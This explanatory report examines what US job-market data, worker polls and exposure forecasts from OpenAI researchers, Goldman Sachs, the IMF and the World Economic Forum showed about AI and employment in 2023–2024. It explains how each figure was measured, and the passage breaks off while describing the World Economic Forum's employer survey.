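# AI and jobs in 2023–2024: worker fears, forecasts and what the job-market data showed

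## What happened to hiring after ChatGPT, and how job-market data is read

Generative AI is software that writes text, draws pictures or produces computer code on request. It became widely known in November 2022, when OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free (OpenAI, 2022). Over the next two years, more workers told pollsters that they feared losing their jobs to AI, and forecasters estimated how many jobs it would eliminate and how many it would add.

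American employment grew by 4.1 million, or 2.6%, between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2024. Employers had 154.2 million people on their payrolls at the start of that period, according to FRED's *All Employees, Total Nonfarm*, the official count as kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They had 158.3 million at the end, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But monthly hires fell from 4.0% of employment to 3.4% over the same period, according to DBnomics' *All areas*, a copy of the Bureau's monthly series. Before 2024, the rate had last been that low in early 2014, excluding the first two months of the pandemic.

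Employment rose while hiring fell. The first step in judging whether AI contributed to the fall is to establish when hiring began to slow.

### The hiring boom and its end

Hiring was unusually high before it fell. Employers added 11.7 million jobs between December 2020 and November 2022, according to Equibles' monthly payroll table, *All Employees, Total Nonfarm*. Much of this was recovery from the COVID-19 lockdowns, since payrolls regained their February 2020 level only in June 2022. But employers were also competing hard for staff. The monthly hires rate reached 4.6% in November 2021, compared with 3.8 to 4.0% through 2019. Job openings peaked at 12.2 million in March 2022, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US job openings fall to 7.6 million in December*.

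That same month, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates to fight inflation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which discourages firms from expanding. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* dates the first rise, from a range of 0–0.25%, to 17 March 2022. By the time ChatGPT appeared, six rises had brought the range to 3.75–4.00%. It peaked at 5.25–5.50% on 27 July 2023, and the Fed did not cut rates until 19 September 2024. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford University, cites two papers that found hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI turned down after the first rate rises but before ChatGPT's release.

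Technology layoffs followed a similar timeline. fDi Intelligence's *Big tech layoffs barely touch pandemic-era hiring* uses data from Layoffs.fyi, a website that tallies job cuts. It reports that layoffs began to rise in March 2022, mostly at small start-ups in businesses sensitive to interest rates, such as finance and property. The large companies followed from November 2022. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce made nearly half of the 147,000 cuts between October 2022 and January 2023. NerdWallet (2024) gives yearly totals of 164,969 for 2022 and 262,682 for 2023.

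The big companies' cuts started in the month ChatGPT was released, and a company could hardly have replaced thousands of staff with a chatbot that was a few weeks old. Fortune (2024) attributed the cuts of early 2023 to workforces that had swollen during the pandemic. The cuts were also small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers laid off or discharged about 19.8 million people in 2023, according to annual estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). The technology cuts would make up 1.3% of that even if all of them had been in the United States.

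Openings kept sliding, to 8.9 million in December 2023 and 7.6 million a year later. Advertisements on the job site Indeed declined as well, though they probably ended 2024 some 12% above their level of February 2020. (That figure is worked back from those of Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, which had postings 6% above the baseline at the end of 2025 after a fall of 5.2% over the year.)

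Unemployment rose only from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.1% in December 2024. The White House's *Learning About Churning* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, interpreted this as a sound labour market settling down after overheating: people were quitting less, employers were hiring less, and layoffs stayed low. The administration had an incentive to present the economy favourably, and its figure for job growth in 2024, 186,000 a month, has since been revised down to about 122,000. Growth nearly stopped in 2025, at 15,000 a month. Labour markets around the world also "cooled but did not collapse" that year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026).

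### From an advertisement to a job

A job posting is an online advertisement. A vacancy and a hire come between the posting and a change in employment, and news reports often confuse these four things.

The official American figures on vacancies and hires come from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) counts a vacancy, or "job opening", only if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively looking for someone from outside. It counts vacancies on the last business day of the month, but hires and separations over the whole month. Hires are all additions to the payroll, and separations are all departures, whether people quit, lost their jobs, retired or died. Employment is the number of people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

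Under these definitions, the measures can diverge widely. A café that finds a waiter through a sign in the window has a vacancy that no website records. A school that advertises in March for a post starting in September has a posting but, under the 30-day rule, no vacancy yet. A firm may advertise for months without hiring anyone, or hire only to replace someone who has left, which leaves employment unchanged. From March 2022 to December 2024, job openings fell by 38% and the hires rate by 23%, while payroll employment rose by 4.6%.

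Employment grows whenever hires exceed separations, so it can rise even when hiring falls. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates, American employers made 65.3 million hires in 2024, 5.1 million fewer than in 2023. Separations fell by 4.6 million to 63.2 million because quits dropped by 5.0 million, while layoffs and discharges rose by 402,000. With fewer people leaving, employers had fewer vacated jobs to fill.

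When hiring falls but layoffs stay low, it is hard to tell whether AI is reducing employment. A fall in hiring does not by itself mean that work is disappearing. But a low layoff rate does not rule out an effect from AI, because employers can shrink their staff by not replacing people who quit.

Hires and separations are gross flows of people, and the difference between them, 2.1 million, is the net change. Forecasts about AI more often give gross and net numbers of jobs. Suppose an insurer closes 100 telephone posts and opens 60 for staff who check a chatbot's answers. The gross loss is 100 jobs, the gross gain is 60 and the net loss is 40. A headline could accurately use any of these figures, but none of them shows whether the telephone staff will get the new posts.

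Even the net job gain for 2024 has since been revised, from 2.1 million to about 1.5 million. The payroll count is based on a sample, and once a year the Bureau adjusts it to match the tax records that nearly all employers file. The Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the total for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Studies that used the earlier numbers therefore started from a higher total.

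Readers of job-market data also need to distinguish shares from counts. Indeed Hiring Lab tracks AI postings, which it defines as those containing at least one term from its list of AI-related words. The number of AI postings almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then dropped sharply. By the end of 2025 it had recovered to 134% above its February 2020 level, still below the 2022 peak. But AI postings made up a record 4.2% of all postings. This share was about 2.2 times its February 2020 level, since all postings had risen only 6% over that period. It was higher than in 2022 because the total number of postings had fallen since then. A claim that demand for AI skills had never been higher would therefore have been true only if demand was measured by share.

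### What AI can do to an occupation

Job-market statistics are grouped by occupation, but AI takes on particular tasks within an occupation. A customer service agent answers routine questions, looks up accounts, calms angry callers, decides on refunds and writes up what happened. A chatbot may be good at answering routine questions but bad at calming angry callers.

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's tasks AI could do, or how much of them people already use AI for, depending on the study. A review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, uses "exposure" for what AI might do, whether assisting the worker or taking over the task, and "usage" for what people in the occupation are doing with AI now. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage. A high exposure score therefore does not predict job loss.

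Automation means that AI does a task in place of the worker, as when a chatbot resets a customer's password without an agent. In complementary use, the worker still does the task, with AI's help. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied complementary use at a large call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues an hour, according to SIEPR's summary. The most skilled agents got no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

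Displacement means that employers want fewer workers for a kind of work because AI does it. Automation does not always lead to displacement, since agents who no longer reset passwords may spend the time on harder calls. Complementary use can also change how many workers are needed. If agents resolve 15% more issues an hour and the number of issues stays the same, the call centre needs about 13% fewer hours of work. If faster service leads the company to offer more of it, the centre may need as many hours as before, or more. A productivity study cannot show which will happen, because that depends on how much service customers and companies want at the new cost.

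### Where the evidence comes from

Economists at the Federal Reserve have studied employers' demand for labour using job postings from Lightcast, which collects them from more than 65,000 sources, including company career pages, job boards and sites that gather other sites' listings (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*). The database covers nearly every job that employers advertise online. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) notes that its pay data are poor and that comparisons over long periods are risky because the mix of jobs advertised online changes. The database also doesn't record whether anyone was hired.

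Liu and Webber found no drop in overall postings at firms or in industries that had adopted AI. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, found that after ChatGPT, automatable positions made up a smaller share of the jobs advertised by more exposed firms. Both findings can be correct, because the mix of jobs advertised can change without the total falling.

Indeed's figures cover only its own site. According to the notes to FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, its index of postings is a seasonally adjusted seven-day average measured against 1 February 2020. That baseline is almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so the index level alone does not show how postings have changed since then. The wording of a posting can also be weak evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab found little indication of how the worker would use AI in roughly a quarter of the postings that mentioned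 it between July 2024 and June 2025.

The standard source on business use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million firms, each answering every 12 weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A firm that used ChatGPT only to draft its own job advertisements could fairly have answered no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the reported rate jumped, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The headline rate also counts firms, not workers, so a bakery with four staff carries the same weight as a bank with forty thousand. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the rate understates the share of workers whose employers use it.

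The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. It includes self-employed people, such as freelance copywriters, whom the payroll survey leaves out, and it records people's age and occupation. But its sample is small, so total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the Bureau of Labor Statistics can tell the change from sampling noise, compared with 122,000 in the payroll survey. Even a severe effect on 22-year-olds in a few exposed occupations could go undetected.

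Such small groups do show up in the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The records give the age and detailed occupation of very large numbers of employees each month. But ADP's clients are not a random sample of American employers, and outsiders cannot freely check the data because the company owns it. In the best-known study of these records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track only firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so that they do not mistake changes in ADP's clientele for changes in employment. This excludes every firm that opened or closed during that period, including any start-up that built its business on AI from the start.

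## How worried workers were, and how to read the polls

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, 22% of American workers told the polling company Gallup that they worried about technology making their job obsolete, up from 15% in 2021. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's research on American society, told Axios that ChatGPT "seems like the obvious catalyst" (*New office lingo*, 2023).

Other surveys over the next 14 months found that between 30% and 71% of workers were worried or concerned about AI and jobs. The results varied mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

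### Gallup's question

Gallup asks people with a full- or part-time job whether they are "worried or not worried" about six setbacks "happening to you, personally, in the near future", including that their job "will become obsolete because of technology". According to Gallup's results file, *Work and Education* (2023), interviewers telephoned 1,014 adults between 1 and 23 August, and 491 of them had jobs and answered this item. The question doesn't mention AI or ChatGPT, so the 22% who said they were worried could include warehouse workers worried about robots as well as copywriters worried about chatbots.

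In each of the four earlier polls (2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021), between 13% and 17% of workers said they were worried. The series has no poll for 2022, so it can't show whether worry was already rising before ChatGPT came out that November.

The other five worries hardly changed, though a general loss of confidence would have raised them too. Worry about layoffs rose from 18% to 20%, far below the 31% of 2009. Worry about pay cuts rose from 23% to 24%, and worry about shorter hours fell by a point. More workers still feared losing benefits (31%) than feared technology. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, only worry about technology rose by more than sampling noise could easily explain.

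### Testing the seven-point rise

Gallup's 2021 results file, *Work and Education*, gives a sample of 506 employed adults. The 2021 and 2023 files both give a maximum margin of sampling error for workers of 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. That makes the range 10–20% for 2021 and 17–27% for 2023. The ranges overlap, so a reader might conclude that nothing had changed.

But 5 points is the margin for an answer that splits the sample in half, and it is smaller for answers near 15% or 22%. It is also unlikely that one poll came out far too low and the other far too high. The right test uses the margin for the difference between the two polls:

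1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 506 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 491) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

This formula assumes a simple random sample. Gallup weights its answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other characteristics, which makes the results somewhat less precise. A simple random sample of 491 would have a maximum margin of 4.4 points, but Gallup reports 5. Increasing the 4.8-point margin for the difference by the same ratio gives 5.4. If Gallup rounded its 5 down from nearly 5.5, the margin for the difference would be about 6.

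Seven points is more than any of these, so worry probably did rise, but the data would fit a rise of anywhere from about 1 point to about 13. The result could also be a fluke, because Gallup tracks six worries. If none of them had really changed, and they moved independently, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one passing a 95% significance test. But a fluke is less plausible here because technology is the worry most people would have picked in advance as likely to change after ChatGPT came out.

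HR Dive, a trade publication, made the poll look more precise than it was by reporting that it covered "more than 1,000 workers", the number of adults in the whole poll. With 1,000 workers in each year, the unweighted margin of error for the difference would have been 3.4 points instead of 4.8. HR Dive also described the increase from 15% to 22% as a 7% rise, but it was a rise of 7 percentage points, or nearly half. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, gave the correct number of workers, 491.

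Polls can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error, because few of the people pollsters approach take part. For two of the surveys described below, the share was about 3% once recruitment is counted. Weighting corrects for differences in age or education between those who answer and those who don't, but not for differences in how anxious they are.

### How the wording changes the answer

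The Heldrich Center, a labour research centre at Rutgers University, asked the same people several versions of the question on 17–19 November 2023. Its sample included 737 people who were working or looking for work, 677 of them employed. *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Heldrich Center for Workforce Development, 2024) reports that 64% of the 737 were very or somewhat concerned about the impact of technology on jobs, and 71% were when the item named artificial intelligence. Naming AI seems to add a few points, though the comparison is imperfect because the AI item came with a definition and the technology item gave automation as an example.

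Asking about the respondent's own job makes a much bigger difference. Only 30% of the employed were concerned that employers' use of AI might eliminate their own job or occupation, and 13% were very concerned. The pattern was the same when the survey left AI out, with 67% concerned about job security for people in work and 41% about their own. People seem more pessimistic about the labour market than about their own place in it, whatever the threat.

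*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) similarly found that workers tended to expect particular technologies to displace jobs but were neutral about what automation would do to their own job security. The paper suggests that workers who agree that a technology will displace jobs may partly be showing that they know a common story about robots. Workers know more about their own jobs than about the whole economy, so the question about their own job security is probably more useful for judging personal risk, though it still measures a belief.

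The time horizon also matters. In 2017 Gallup asked workers how likely it was that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job. The share who thought this likely within five years was 5% among graduates and 16% among other workers, so the share among all workers must lie between those figures. For the next 20 years, the share among all workers was 26%.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked workers about the future without specifying a time frame. It surveyed 5,273 workers on 7–13 October 2024, a sample ten times the size of Gallup's, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports that 52% felt worried about how employers might use AI in the workplace and 36% felt hopeful, though respondents could name more than one feeling. When asked how workplace AI would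 affect their own job opportunities in the long run, 32% expected fewer opportunities, 6% expected more, and 31% expected little difference.

In its *Work in America* survey of April 2023, the American Psychological Association asked about job duties instead of whole jobs. Of about 2,500 workers, 38% worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete. A bookkeeper who expected software to take over invoices but not the whole job could answer yes to this question and no to Gallup's.

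| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, April 2023 | about 2,500 workers | AI making some or all of one's own duties obsolete | 38% worried |
| Gallup, August 2023 | 491 workers | Technology making one's own job obsolete in the near future | 22% worried |
| Heldrich Center for Workforce Development, November 2023 | 677 workers | AI eliminating one's own job or occupation | 30% concerned |
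| Same survey | 737 workers and jobseekers | Impact of technology on jobs | 64% concerned |
| Same survey | 737 workers and jobseekers | Impact of AI on jobs | 71% concerned |
| Lin and Parker, October 2024 | 5,273 workers | Future use of AI in the workplace | 52% worried |
| Same survey | 5,273 workers | AI's effect on one's own job opportunities in the long run | 32% expected fewer |

Polls elsewhere also find high levels of concern when they ask about jobs in general. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of attitudes in Latin America, reports that over 70% of respondents to a 2024 British government tracking survey were concerned about AI causing unemployment. *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong, 2025) reports that 71% of 4,446 American adults in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put people out of work permanently. That headline could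 easily be misread to mean that seven in ten workers feared for their own jobs, which the poll didn't measure.

Other poll questions mix technology with other causes of job insecurity. *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) cited a 2026 survey in which 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete because they lacked the skills they needed. *Only one in five workers feel like their jobs are safe* (Burleigh, 2026) reported low confidence in job security, which could reflect layoffs, weak hiring or rising unemployment as much as AI.

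### Which workers worried

Gallup attributed almost all of the 2023 rise to university graduates. The share of graduates who worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24%. *U.S. Workers' Job Worries Easing; Still Above 2019 Levels*, Gallup's report on the 2021 poll, gave 7% for graduates and 22% for other workers, but these differences are too small to matter. The 2023 sample contained 239 graduates. If the 2021 sample had about as many, the margin of error for the change among graduates would be around 7 points, so a 12-point rise is hard to attribute to chance.

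Among workers with no education beyond high school, worry about technology (32%) was about as common as worry about layoffs (29%), shorter hours (32%) and lower pay (35%). Only 78 people were in this group, so each figure could be off by 10 points or more. Workers in households earning under $50,000 also reported high levels of almost every worry, so their fear of technology may have been part of a more general insecurity. Graduates were more likely to worry about technology (20%) than about layoffs (14%) or shorter hours (10%).

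Younger workers were more worried than older ones. 28% of those aged 18 to 34 were worried, compared with 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 14% of those aged 55 and over. In 2021, the share was 17% in both of the younger groups, according to HR Dive.

The other surveys seem to give conflicting results on education. In the Heldrich survey, 36% of employed people without a four-year degree were concerned about AI eliminating their job, compared with 20% of those with one. In Pew's survey, 57% of graduates were worried, compared with 48% of non-graduates.

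Pew's method is part of the explanation. Seventeen per cent of workers had not heard of AI use in the workplace. Pew did not ask them how they felt about it, but still counted them when calculating the percentages. Graduates were more likely to have heard of it (91%, against 76% of other workers). Dividing the share of each group who were worried by the share who had heard of AI use gives 63% for both, so among workers who had heard of it, graduates were no more likely to be worried than others.

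The same adjustment widens the gap by income. In Pew's published figures, 37% of lower-income workers and 26% of upper-income workers expected fewer job opportunities. Among those who had heard of workplace AI, the figures are 50% and 28%. Many lower-income workers were counted as unworried in the published figures only because they weren't asked. Upper-income workers were also more hopeful and excited about AI.

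### Whether worry followed exposure

Many graduates write text or computer code at work, so the jump in worry among them in Gallup's poll looks like a response to their jobs' exposure to AI. But education is only a rough guide to a person's occupation, and the published results don't break answers down by job.

In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Gallup researcher Christos Makridis tested the link with four waves of a separate Gallup survey of workers, from 2023 to early 2026. The study scored each worker's occupation by the share of its tasks that a generative model could do at least as well as a person. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to expect AI or other technology to eliminate their job within five years. But the gap only began to widen in early 2026, so exposure was probably a weaker guide to fear in 2023 and 2024. Workers with equally exposed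 jobs could also differ in how much they feared losing them. Employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected, were six to seven percentage points less likely to report the fear.

Later evidence from other countries is similar. In *What is Work For?* (2026), which draws on surveys in four countries, 40% of white-collar workers saw a high threat of AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation had mostly threatened routine manual work.

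*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), an early study, seems to show the opposite. It compared the tone of tweets about generative AI from people in 30 occupations with two published exposure scores, and people in more exposed occupations tended to be more positive. But liking a tool doesn't show that someone expects to keep their job. An illustrator can enjoy using an image generator and still fear losing commissions to it. People who tweet about new software are also hardly typical of their occupation.

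In most waves of Makridis' data, workers who used AI at work daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. But only 3 to 4% of all workers gave that answer in most waves.

Pew's data suggest a smaller difference. Of workers who did at least some of their work with AI, 42% expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 30% of other workers. But a fifth of those other workers had never heard of workplace AI, and excluding them raises the 30% to about 38%. AI users were also more likely to expect more opportunities (15% compared with 5%), so they were more likely to expect AI to affect job opportunities in one direction or the other.

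It isn't clear that using AI itself causes the fear. Frequent users tend to work for employers that have adopted AI, and those employers may be changing in other ways. In early 2026, Gallup found that 33% of employees at very large organisations that had adopted AI reported a shrinking workforce, compared with 23% at those that had not.

### What worried workers did

Fear of AI could affect the labour market even where it was mistaken, if it changed how people behaved. Makridis' study offers the best evidence, because Gallup surveyed the same workers repeatedly. When people thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, they were 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another one than when they did not. They also reported more burnout and less job satisfaction.

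Comparing people with themselves rules out the possibility that anxious people are more inclined to job-hunt, but a change at work could still cause both the anxiety and the job search. If a company announces cuts and a new AI system in the same month, its staff may start looking for jobs because of the cuts. The effect is also modest, and people who look for a new job don't always leave their old one. As the previous section described, Americans were quitting less in 2024.

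There is less evidence about training. Half of the workers in Pew's survey had taken a class or had extra training in the previous year, and 24% of those, or about 12% of all workers, said some of it concerned AI. Pew did not report whether worried workers were more likely to train, and some employers may have required the training. Only 35% of workers thought AI skills were very or extremely important for success in today's economy, far fewer than said the same of writing, speaking and critical thinking. Pew and Gallup surveyed people who already had jobs, so their polls cannot show whether fear of AI changed what students chose to study.

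### The polls since 2024

Gallup's figure rose seven points in a year to 27% in August 2026, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). It was therefore 20% in 2025, slightly below its 2023 level, so worry did not climb steadily as AI improved. This time it rose among both graduates and non-graduates, according to Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news story on the poll.

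Gallup's *Work and Education* poll surveyed 507 workers in 2026. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between the two years is around 6 points, so the latest rise only just exceeds it. The 5-point difference between 2023 and 2026 is within the margin and could be chance, but the 12-point difference between 2021 and 2026 is too large to be chance.

Fewer workers expected to lose their job than worried about it. When Gallup asked separately about the next five years, 18% of workers in 2026 said technology was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job, up from 15% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

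Pew's more recent figures come from a different question, which Pew asked all adults, employed or not. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades when asked in June 2026, up from 61% in 2024. Young adults had been more optimistic than people aged 30 to 64, but the two groups were now about level. The 73% isn't comparable with the 32% of workers who expected fewer opportunities in 2024, because those workers were asked about their own prospects.

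## What was forecast in 2023 and 2024, and how each number was made

Forecasters estimated that AI could automate work equal to 300 million full-time jobs, that 40% of the world's employment was exposed to it, and that employers would eliminate 83 million jobs by 2027. Only the last figure refers to jobs expected to disappear, and more of the employers surveyed for it expected AI to add jobs than to cut them.

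Some forecasters scored the tasks that AI could do, one organisation surveyed employers, and the US government's statisticians adjusted past trends.

### Scoring tasks one by one

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much American work could be done faster with large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. For each task they asked whether a model could at least halve the time a person needs, without lowering the quality. They then gave it one of three labels:

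- E0: the model would save little or no time, or would make the work worse.
- E1: the model alone, used through ChatGPT or something similar, could halve the time.
- E2: the model alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

The authors did some of the labelling themselves, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models did much of the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately.

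From these labels the authors calculated three scores for each occupation. Alpha is the share of tasks labelled E1, and zeta is the share labelled either E1 or E2. Beta, their main measure, counts each E2 task as half a task, because employers would first have to invest in the extra software:

beta = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its alpha is 20%, its beta is 40% and its zeta is 60%.

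About 80% of American workers were in occupations with a beta of at least 10%, and about 19% were in occupations with a beta of at least 50%. An occupation can have a beta below 50% even if AI could speed up more than half of its tasks, as in the example, where AI could speed up six of the ten. The usual summary, that 19% of workers could see AI affect at least half of their tasks, therefore doesn't quite match what beta measures.

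The 19% also depends heavily on counting E2 tasks as half. By the human labels, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to models alone, which assumes that nobody builds useful software on top of them. Counting E2 tasks in full raises the figure to as much as 49%, but assumes that all of that software gets built.

The labels are uncertain. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they may have misjudged work they had never done. The human labellers and GPT-4 chose the same label only about 66% of the time, although their scores were closer when averaged over occupations. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues attributed to ignoring how important each task is to the job. The labels also describe the technology of early 2023, and models have improved greatly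 since.

Even if every label were correct, the number of lost jobs could not be calculated from them. The paper does not predict when employers would adopt the models, and its score does not distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them. Having half its tasks exposed also does not mean a job loses half its work. If every task takes equal time and AI halves the time for the exposed ones, the job takes a quarter less time.

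Readers often missed this distinction. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* repeated claims that 19% of the workforce could have over half of their tasks "automated by AI". Another chapter noted that the research did not distinguish automating a task from helping with it.

### Goldman Sachs's 300 million jobs

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, also started from O\*NET. Their report of March 2023, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, scored broad work activities instead of individual tasks. They reached 300 million in six steps:

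1. They judged that generative AI could automate 13 of O\*NET's 39 work activities, including processing information, scheduling work and performing administrative activities.
2. They assumed that AI could handle these activities up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. Completing tax forms for a small business is at level 4. Running employee benefits for a large computer sales firm is at level 6, so they assumed AI could not do it.
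3. For each of more than 900 occupations, they estimated the share of the workload that AI could replace, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of physical or outdoor work.
4. They averaged the results across occupations according to how many people worked in each. The answer was 25% of work in the United States and 24% in the euro area.
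5. They extended the estimate to the rest of the world by adjusting for each country's mix of industries, and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. This gave 18% of work worldwide.
6. They expressed the 18% as full-time jobs, which came to 300 million.

The last step adds up parts of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four accountants, the method counts one full-time job as exposed, even though all four might keep their jobs. The total also depends on which estimate of the global workforce is used. Three hundred million is 18% of about 1.7 billion, which matches an estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, cited by the World Economic Forum. A broader estimate that includes informal employment is 3.3 billion, and 18% of that is almost 600 million.

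The economists tested some of their assumptions. The American share fell from 25% to 14% if AI could do only much easier tasks, and rose only to 27% if it could do much harder ones. It rose more, to 35%, if AI could work with robots on physical tasks, which the original estimate left out.

The report also gives a figure much closer to an estimate of job losses. "For illustration", Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the weighted tasks, and would complement workers in jobs where it could do 10 to 49%. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of current American employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. Seven per cent of US payroll employment when ChatGPT was released is about 11 million jobs. The share of jobs replaced is much smaller than the quarter of work that AI could do because few occupations reached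 the 50% threshold.

The 7% is still a gross figure, since the economists expected most displaced workers to find other jobs. It also has no date, because they assumed that the effects would take ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI. The productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after those technologies were invented. The economists left the findings out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts because they considered the uncertainty too large. Goldman Sachs later estimated that 2.5% of American employment would be at risk if the current uses of AI spread across the economy.

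### The IMF's 40%

In January 2024, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) found in *Gen-AI* that about 40% of workers worldwide were in "high-exposure occupations", rising to 60% in advanced economies. Their paper was a staff discussion note, which gives its authors' views and not necessarily the IMF's, though news reports tended to treat the number as the IMF's own.

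The exposure scores came from an existing index by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. The index compares ten applications of AI with 52 human abilities, and scores an occupation higher if it relies on abilities that overlap with what AI does. The scores are relative, so they rank a telemarketer above a dishwasher but don't measure how much of either job AI could do.

Cazzaniga and colleagues turned the ranking into a percentage by classing occupations above the median as highly exposed. They then used ILO data to count the people working in those occupations in more than 100 countries. Advanced economies had higher shares because more of their people work in offices. In India, where many people farm or do manual work, the share was 26%.

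This method puts about half of all occupations in the high-exposure group regardless of what AI can do. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking and the 40% would stay the same. The figure shows where AI is likely to matter more, but not how much it will matter. The note's summary also omits the word "high", stating that almost 40% of global employment "is exposed to AI", which sounds like an absolute measurement.

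A second score helps to separate risk from opportunity. It estimates how far an occupation's setting protects its workers from replacement, for example because mistakes are serious or because society wants a person to take the decision. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but the authors thought that few societies would let unsupervised AI decide court cases. They again divided occupations at the median:

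| Group of countries | Highly exposed, well protected | Highly exposed, less protected | All highly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The middle column comes closest to a count of workers at risk, but it is also relative, and the protection score depends partly on its designers' judgement. A lawyer in the protected group could still lose work to a colleague who uses AI better. The paper held the size of each industry and the tasks in each occupation fixed, and did not estimate how quickly employers would adopt AI.

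### Why exposure is not a forecast of job losses

Estimates of the share of American workers or work exposed to AI were 19%, 25%, about 60% and 80%, depending on the method. They measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 19% and 80% are the shares of workers in occupations that met a higher and a lower threshold on the same score. The 25% is a share of work, and the 60% is the share of workers in occupations in the top half of a ranking.

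A forecaster would need at least three more numbers to estimate job losses from any of the three exposure studies: how many employers will adopt AI by a given date, how much of the exposed work they will give it, and how much of the saved time they will use to cut jobs instead of producing more. None of the studies estimated all three.

Suppose that AI could do 25% of the work in an economy. If employers with a third of the workforce adopt it within five years, automate half of the exposed work and cut jobs to match half of the time saved, employment falls by about 2%:

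0.25 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.021

If each of the three shares is 80% instead, the fall is about 13%. These inputs are invented, but the same exposure figure is consistent with both results. Neither result includes jobs that AI might create, so the total number of jobs could fall by less, or rise.

### How 803 companies became 83 million lost jobs

The World Economic Forum based its forecast for 2023 to 2027 on a survey of employers' expectations. Senior executives answered for 803 companies with a combined 11.3 million employees in 45 economies, an average of about 14,000 employees per company. The survey deliberately focused on large multinationals and on companies that matter locally because of their size, so it left out small businesses (World Economic Forum, appendix).

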